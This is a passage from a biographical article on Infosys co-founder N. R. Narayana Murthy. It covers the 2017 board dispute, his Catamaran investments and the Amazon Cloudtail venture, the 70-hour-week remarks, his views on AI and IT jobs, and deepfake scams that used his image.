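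By Murthy's account, he got a different answer each time he asked. R. Seshasayee, by then chairman, told shareholders in June 2016 that Bansal knew a lot of price-sensitive information. Ten days later he told the founders that the company's general counsel had made the decision. In July one director said the reason was confidential, and another said the founders would have to sign a non-disclosure agreement to hear it. In October, Seshasayee said the board had felt generous. All but the first of these answers came in private conversations, and the board later accused Murthy of taking its members' words out of context.

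He also objected to executive pay. The founders had already questioned a rise for Sikka, and in April 2017 Murthy criticised one for the chief operating officer, Pravin Rao. He put it at 60 to 70 per cent, including performance pay, while most employees got 6 to 8 per cent, and called this "grossly unfair". Rahim (2017), in *The Founder of Infosys Criticized a Top Executive’s Pay Hike*, cites the company's filing, which described the rise as 35 per cent. Only 24 per cent of the founding group's shares were voted, all in favour. The board could therefore say that shareholders, including some founders, had approved the rise.

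The most serious allegations came from anonymous complainants, not from Murthy. In February 2017 SEBI passed on two complaints alleging wrongdoing in the $200 million purchase of Panaya, an Israeli software company, and a cover-up over Bansal's severance. Infosys (2017) denied that any of its managers had held an earlier investment in Panaya and called it slanderous to suggest that they had gained from the deal.

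The board hired the American law firm Gibson Dunn and the consultancy Control Risks to investigate. In June, Infosys' *Conclusion of Independent Investigation Into Allegations Made by Anonymous Whistleblower* (2017) reported that they had interviewed more than 50 people, searched thousands of emails and found "no evidence whatsoever" for the new allegations. The board published only a summary. Murthy asked for the full report because, he said, the summary did not cover the board's conduct over the severance. He was largely right. The investigators wrote that two earlier inquiries into Bansal's departure had been thorough and their findings reasonable, but the summary omitted those findings and did not explain how the board had reached its decision.

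### Sikka's resignation

Sikka resigned on 18 August 2017, complaining of "false, baseless, malicious and increasingly personal attacks", as quoted in DW's *Vishal Sikka resigns as Infosys CEO after rift with founders* (2017). The board's statement, reproduced in DeshGujarat's *Official press statements by Infosys on Vishal Sikka’s resignation* (2017), called Murthy's "continuous assault" the primary reason for Sikka's resignation. The board also accused Murthy of demanding changes in policy and management and board seats for people of his choice, all without his name attached, and of threatening to go to the press if the directors refused. It said that Gibson Dunn had interviewed him and that he had offered no evidence.

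Murthy replied the same day that he was not seeking "any money, position for children, or power", according to Udayavani's *Upset by Infy board's charges, will respond at right time* (2017). He refused to answer the accusations in detail, saying it was beneath his dignity. India TV, citing Mint, reported that nine days earlier he had emailed some of his advisers that at least three independent directors thought Sikka better suited to be chief technology officer than chief executive. If his account was accurate, Sikka's position was weak for reasons other than Murthy's letters. The board denied any such division.

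The most damaging criticism came from Omkar Goswami, a friend who had sat on the board with Murthy for years. In an open letter, he told Murthy to "learn to walk away", as Murthy had promised to do when Sikka took over, and blamed him for a crisis that had cut the share price by 9.6 per cent in one day, as quoted in domain-b's *Learn to walk away, senior Infosys official tells Narayana Murthy* (2017).

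Murthy said in his defence that he had to choose between keeping quiet and protecting the company. Shareholders are entitled to ask about a payment like Bansal's, and the founders still owned 12.75 per cent of Infosys. But most shareholders could not summon directors to private meetings or put a letter on the front pages. The board's complaint was strong mainly because Murthy had a chairman's influence without a chairman's duties.

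### Nilekani's review

On 24 August Nilekani returned as non-executive chairman. Seshasayee and two other directors resigned, and Sikka gave up the transitional post he had taken six days earlier. The next day the new board called the differences with Murthy "unfortunate" and said it had not meant to cause him distress, according to Infosys' *Outcome of Board Meeting* (2017). The board did not withdraw the accusations. Murthy told shareholders on 29 August that they could sleep better with Nilekani in charge.

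Two months later, after reviewing the investigations, Nilekani said he was "fully persuaded" that they were right and that the Panaya allegations had no merit. He and the board concluded that Infosys had disclosed the severance properly and on time. They kept the full report secret, arguing that future whistleblowers and witnesses would not speak freely if they expected it to be published. Murthy stood by all his questions and said, as quoted in Rediff's *Was it Narayana Murthy's crusade or just a petty fight?* (2017), "Sadly, it appears we will no longer know the truth."

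Nilekani's conclusion on Panaya carries weight because he had little reason to protect the old board. Murthy says Nilekani was one of the founders who questioned Seshasayee about the severance in 2016. But Nilekani also had a reason to want the affair over, and outsiders still cannot check the report.

Murthy got part of what he wanted on severance. domain-b's *Infosys board clears Panay probe, but keeps it under wraps* (2017) reports that Infosys compared its severance pay with that of companies around the world and rewrote its senior managers' contracts. The board probably thought the old arrangements were unsatisfactory. It never explained publicly why Bansal had been worth so much, and Nilekani did not discuss the executive pay rises, Scroll.in reported.

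In December 2017 the board chose Salil Parekh, an executive at the French consulting firm Capgemini, as the next chief executive. He was also not a founder.

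## Catamaran Ventures, honours and public statements, including those on AI

Murthy sold about ₹174 crore of Infosys shares in October 2009 to start an investment firm, Catamaran Ventures. Sudha Murty sold more, and together they put in about ₹600 crore, then roughly $130 million. Catamaran invests the family's own money, so it can hold a stake longer than a fund that must repay outside investors. In recent years two former Infosys executives have run it, M. D. Ranganath as chairman and Deepak Padaki as president.

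Catamaran's early investments included SKS, which made small loans to poor women, and Hector Beverages, which sells traditional Indian drinks under the Paper Boat brand. Later it invested in the rocket company SpaceX, the online insurer Acko and the Indian aircraft-parts maker Aequs. Its most disputed business was a joint venture with Amazon.

### Cloudtail and the foreign-investment rules

In 2014 Catamaran and Amazon formed Prione Business Services, with Catamaran holding 51 per cent and Amazon 49. Prione owned Cloudtail, which bought goods in bulk and sold them to shoppers on Amazon's Indian site. Cloudtail became one of the site's largest sellers, with revenue of about ₹16,600 crore in the year to March 2021.

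India lets a foreign-owned company run an online marketplace for other businesses, but not hold its own stock and sell it to consumers. The aim is to protect small shopkeepers from foreign companies that can afford to sell at a loss. In 2016 the government barred marketplaces from taking more than 25 per cent of their sales from one seller. From February 2019 it also barred any seller in which the marketplace or one of its group companies owned shares. Two companies count as part of the same group if one can exercise 26 per cent or more of the other's votes.

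When the 2019 rule took effect, Cloudtail's goods disappeared from Amazon's site. They returned within days, after Amazon cut its stake in Prione to 24 per cent and Catamaran raised its own to 76 per cent.

Small retailers thought this changed little. The Confederation of All India Traders accused Amazon of using favoured sellers to get around the law and undercut ordinary shops. In January 2020 the Competition Commission of India ordered an investigation of Amazon and its rival Flipkart, after Delhi traders complained of deep discounts and preferential listings. In February 2021 Reuters, citing internal Amazon documents, reported that 35 of the site's more than 400,000 sellers accounted for about two-thirds of its sales in early 2019. Cloudtail and one other seller part-owned by Amazon together accounted for about 35 per cent of the site's sales.

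Amazon replied that it obeyed Indian law, treated all sellers fairly and left them to set their own prices. The 24 per cent stake seems to have kept Cloudtail within the wording of the 2019 rule. But a seller that gets nearly all its customers from one website depends on that website regardless of who owns the seller, and this was the retailers' real complaint.

On 9 August 2021 the Supreme Court refused to halt the commission's investigation. The same day, Amazon and Catamaran announced that they would not renew the venture when its term ended in May 2022. They did not blame the regulators, and they credited Prione with helping 300,000 sellers and entrepreneurs go online. Amazon arranged to buy Catamaran's share, and Cloudtail stopped selling on the site. In 2024 Reuters reported that the commission's investigators had found that Amazon and Flipkart favoured selected sellers, which both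 companies deny.

### Honours and the "father of Indian IT"

| Year | Honour | Awarding body |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Padma Shri | Government of India |
| 2007 | Honorary Commander of the Order of the British Empire (CBE) | United Kingdom |
| 2007 | Ernst Weber Engineering Leadership Recognition | IEEE, the international engineers' association |
| 2008 | Padma Vibhushan, India's second-highest civilian honour | Government of India |
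| 2008 | Officer of the Legion of Honour | France |
| 2012 | Hoover Medal | A joint board of American engineering societies |

Murthy is also a foreign member of the US National Academy of Engineering and a fellow of its Indian counterpart. A host listed these memberships at a talk in Kochi, transcribed in *Cochin Chamber's India Forward Talk Series with N R Narayana Murthy* (2026). The host also introduced him as the man who developed the global delivery model, but other companies had used its main elements before Infosys.

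Journalists often call Murthy the "father of the Indian IT sector", but many people in the industry give that title to F. C. Kohli. Kohli, an MIT-trained electrical engineer, joined Tata Consultancy Services in 1969, the year Murthy finished at Kanpur, and led it until 1996. Tata Consultancy was exporting software about seven years before Infosys was founded, and it is still the larger company. If "father" means the person who started the industry, Kohli has the better claim. Murthy did more to make the industry famous, through the Nasdaq listing, the staff shareholders who became rich and his willingness to speak publicly.

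### The 70-hour week

Murthy drew his widest criticism in October 2023 for remarks on a podcast with Mohandas Pai, the former Infosys head of human resources. He said that India's productivity was among the lowest in the world and compared the country with Germany and Japan after the Second World War. He wanted young Indians to say, "This is my country. I'd like to work 70 hours a week", according to The Better India's *How ChatGPT Changed the Way Narayana Murthy Works* (2025).

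He later gave a moral reason for working long hours. In Kolkata in December 2024 he pointed out that 800 million Indians received free food rations, and asked who would work hard if educated people did not. In Mumbai the following month he softened the demand, saying that he had worked such hours himself for decades but that nobody could tell others to do so, and that people should think it over for themselves. But in a Republic TV interview in November 2025, he held up China's "9-9-6" schedule, 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, as an example for young Indians.

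China is an awkward example because its Supreme People's Court declared 9-9-6 illegal in 2021. Indian law has long set the ordinary factory week at 48 hours, with double pay for overtime. The rules for office staff vary between states, so an employer who demands a 70-hour week could be breaking the law, even though a person who chooses to work those hours may not be.

Doctors objected to the 70-hour week on health grounds. In 2021 the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization estimated that people who work 55 hours or more a week have a 35 per cent higher risk of stroke and a 17 per cent higher risk of dying from heart disease than those who work 35 to 40 hours. The estimates come from observational studies that followed people over time, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

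The economic objection is that longer hours do not raise productivity, which is output per hour. The economist John Pencavel (2014) found in *The Productivity of Working Hours* that British munitions workers in the First World War who worked 70 hours a week produced little more than those who worked 56. The exact limit may not apply to programming. But Indians already worked long weeks by international standards when Murthy spoke, so short hours can hardly explain the country's low productivity.

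Murthy seems to accept much of this argument. In Kochi in April 2026, he defined productivity as what a person produces in an hour and compared hard work without discipline, quality or precision to "motion without progress". He did not explain how that fits with a 70-hour week.

### What he has said about AI

In March 2025, at a conference for entrepreneurs in Mumbai, Murthy complained that it had become fashionable in India to talk of AI for everything. He said he had seen ordinary programs passed off as AI and called most of what was on offer "silly, old programmes", according to NDTV's *Most So-Called AI Things Are Silly, Old Programmes* (2025).

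The complaint was reasonable, since a company can attract customers and investors by relabelling ordinary automation as AI. His technical explanation was less sound. He treated machine learning and deep learning as separate principles, the first using supervised algorithms and the second unsupervised ones. Deep learning is a kind of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Engineers often train these networks with supervised methods, in which the training examples come with the right answers attached, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog". Murthy also described deep learning as creating new branches in a program. Training adjusts the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another, and it leaves the program's code unchanged.

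He said at the same event that AI would eliminate some jobs but could expand the economy if people used it to assist workers. One of his examples was autonomous vehicles, which doesn't fit his point well because they replace drivers.

By June 2025 he was using ChatGPT himself, after his son Rohan introduced him to it. He told Moneycontrol, an Indian business news site, that it had cut the time he needed to prepare a lecture from 25–30 hours to five. NDTV's *From 30 Hours To 5* reports this as a fivefold gain in productivity. The figure is his own estimate for one kind of task, and it is weak evidence of how much faster a team of programmers would work.

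Asianet Newsable's *From 30 to 5 hours* (2025) reports that in the same interview he compared AI with the arrival of computers in banks. He expanded on the comparison that December at IIT Bombay's technology festival. He said that routine jobs would go, but that core banking systems, which keep all of a bank's accounts on central computers, had let Indian banks grow far larger and employ more people. According to Storyboard18, he added that British trade unions had opposed bank automation in the 1970s but accepted it after long discussions.

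The banking example shows that automation can accompany rising employment when cheaper service attracts many new customers. Employment grew partly because the computers of the time could keep accounts but not advise borrowers or win clients, so the growing banks still needed people for that work. AI can also do some of the new tasks that growth creates, a difference Murthy did not address.

He has been firmer about the limits of AI. At Delhi University in February 2026 he called AI a blessing and thought it unlikely ever to surpass the human mind, according to Devdiscourse's *N R Narayana Murthy*. He had already said in April 2023 that nothing could beat the human mind, according to Storyboard18's *Nothing can beat the human mind, not even ChatGPT, says Narayana Murthy* (2023). Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, so he presumably means the mind as a whole, but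 he has not named a result that would change his opinion.

Later that month he gave a joint interview with Aditya Puri, the former head of HDFC Bank, published as *AI Hype Must Cool Down!* (2026). The title reflects the opinion of Puri, who said there was "too much hype" about AI. Murthy said that in his own experiments a sharper mind got more out of the tools, and that "the world will not end for smart and hardworking people". This may reassure the best graduates, but it is closer to a warning for the hundreds of thousands of people of more ordinary ability whom the Indian IT industry has employed.

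In Kochi in April he went further, saying that the belief in cheap labour as a competitive advantage was India's "most dangerous old idea" and a "trap". He said that robots do not ask for pay rises and AI does not take sick leave. He recalled visiting a Daimler-Benz forging shop in Germany one evening and finding the machines running with nobody there. He argued that India must move from labour-intensive to "intellect-intensive" work. Infosys had grown on the gap between Indian and American salaries, so Murthy was in effect saying that the advantage behind his own company would not last.

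### The Gandhinagar lecture

Murthy gave his fullest account of AI and jobs on 4 December 2026 at IIT Gandhinagar, in the first lecture in the series named after his teacher Rajaraman. He said AI was taking over the routine coding, testing and documentation that had employed much of India's software workforce. He said the country's task was to ensure that Indians built the technology and "to turn AI from a job eliminator into a job creator", as IANS quotes him.

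林 (2026), in *印孚瑟斯創辦人穆爾蒂喊話IT產業*, reports that his first recommendation was for firms to move gradually from billing by headcount or hours to billing for results. Suppose a supplier processes a client's insurance claims in 1,000 hours a month at $25 an hour, and AI then halves the hours. If the supplier bills by the hour, its revenue falls from $25,000 to $12,500. If it instead charges for each claim it processes correctly, and the monthly bill is $20,000, the client still saves $5,000 and the supplier keeps much of the benefit. The supplier also takes on more risk, because it earns nothing for claims it gets wrong.

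This change protects the supplier's revenue, but the 500 hours disappear under either contract. To keep the same number of people busy, the supplier would need twice as much work of this kind, or other work for them. Murthy expects demand for software to rise as it becomes cheaper to make. He suggested that firms build information systems that were previously impossible, prepare clients' old systems for AI and spend more on research. He also saw a market among India's small businesses, hospitals, schools and farmers for affordable services in Indian languages. He is probably right that cheaper software will find new buyers, though farmers and small clinics cannot pay what American banks pay.

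Murthy said that when AI takes over an employee's work, "a company's first duty is to move that person to higher-value work". Pavithran reports in *Will AI replace IT jobs?* that Murthy also wanted companies to publish the number of people they redeploy each year. That would put some pressure on managers, but the figure would mean little unless companies also published their dismissals, since a company could redeploy 5,000 people and dismiss 10,000.

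He advised students to learn mathematics, statistics and logic thoroughly, to communicate clearly, and to know at least one field well. He also advised them to learn to use AI tools and check their output. Such checking depends on knowledge of the field, since someone who does not understand insurance is unlikely to notice when a program applies the wrong rule to a claim. He asked colleges to update their courses regularly and companies to offer paid apprenticeships in which young engineers would use AI under experienced mentors.

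### Should firms still hire freshers?

Newspapers differed in how they reported Murthy's remarks about freshers, the new graduates IT companies hire. Hindustan Times' *Narayana Murthy urges IT firms to ‘redeploy’ employees affected by AI* (2026) reports that he urged companies to continue hiring them. The Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026) said in its headline that large-scale fresher hiring is unlikely at present.

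Murthy said the mass recruitment of the past three or four decades was unlikely to return soon, but he advised companies to keep recruiting in smaller numbers. Otherwise, he warned, the industry would have "no architects ten years from now". Architects are the senior engineers who design a system as a whole, and they usually learn to do this by first working for years on parts of systems.

The argument is strong for the industry but weaker for any one company. A firm that trains a fresher pays for it now, and a rival can hire the experienced architect later. Each firm therefore still has a reason to leave the training to others, despite Murthy's appeal to duty.

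Infosys had already cut its hiring of freshers from about 85,000 in the year to March 2022 to 11,900 in the year to March 2024, and it aimed for about 20,000 in the year to March 2026. By these figures, it was already doing roughly what Murthy recommends. AI cannot fully explain the drop, because much of it came when clients cut spending after the pandemic boom, before AI could do much of a fresher's job.

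His rule on redeployment is harder for the industry to follow. In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2 per cent of its staff, mostly at middle and senior levels. Its chief executive, K. Krithivasan, said the company was making the cuts because of mismatched skills and because it had been unable to place some people on projects, and denied that productivity gains from AI were the reason. If a company this large cannot find other work for 2 per cent of its staff, smaller firms may struggle to follow Murthy's rule as AI takes over more tasks.

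Murthy found more encouraging job figures outside the IT services firms. According to Andhrajyothy, he expected global capability centres, the offices in India where foreign companies do their own technical work, to provide 510,000 jobs in 2026, 66 per cent of them requiring skills in AI, data or automation. The benefit to new graduates depends on how many of these jobs are open to people without experience. The centres can also take work away from companies like Infosys, since a foreign bank with its own engineers in Bangalore has less need for a supplier.

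Murthy's co-founder Nandan Nilekani was more optimistic. In October 2026 he dismissed fears of job losses in Indian IT services as "hogwash" and "disaster marketing", according to Rediff's *Nandan Nilekani* (2026). He argued that companies would need more help from IT firms because adopting AI means reorganising a business in complicated ways. Murthy also expects new work, but he accepts that the old entry-level jobs are disappearing.

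### Safety and regulation

In his reported remarks on AI, Murthy has not proposed laws for it or discussed whether people could lose control of very capable systems, though he speaks often and may have done either elsewhere. He came closest to discussing safety at Gandhinagar, when he asked companies to make sure that AI systems were accurate and secure, which is ordinary good engineering.

In December 2023 fraudsters circulated AI-generated deepfake videos in which Murthy appeared to endorse an investment platform called Quantum AI. *Narayana Murthy Deepfake Videos Row* (Rahul M, 2023) reports that he denied any connection with it or with several other automated trading schemes, and asked the public to report such material to regulators. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents classed one news report of the affair as background information because it described no actual harm (*Narayana Murthy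 Targeted by Deepfake Endorsement Scam Using AI-Generated Content*, 2023). Between February and May 2025, however, a 59-year-old man in Pune lost ₹4.3 million after watching a fake video of Murthy and Sudha Murty promoting a share-trading platform, Outlook Money reports.
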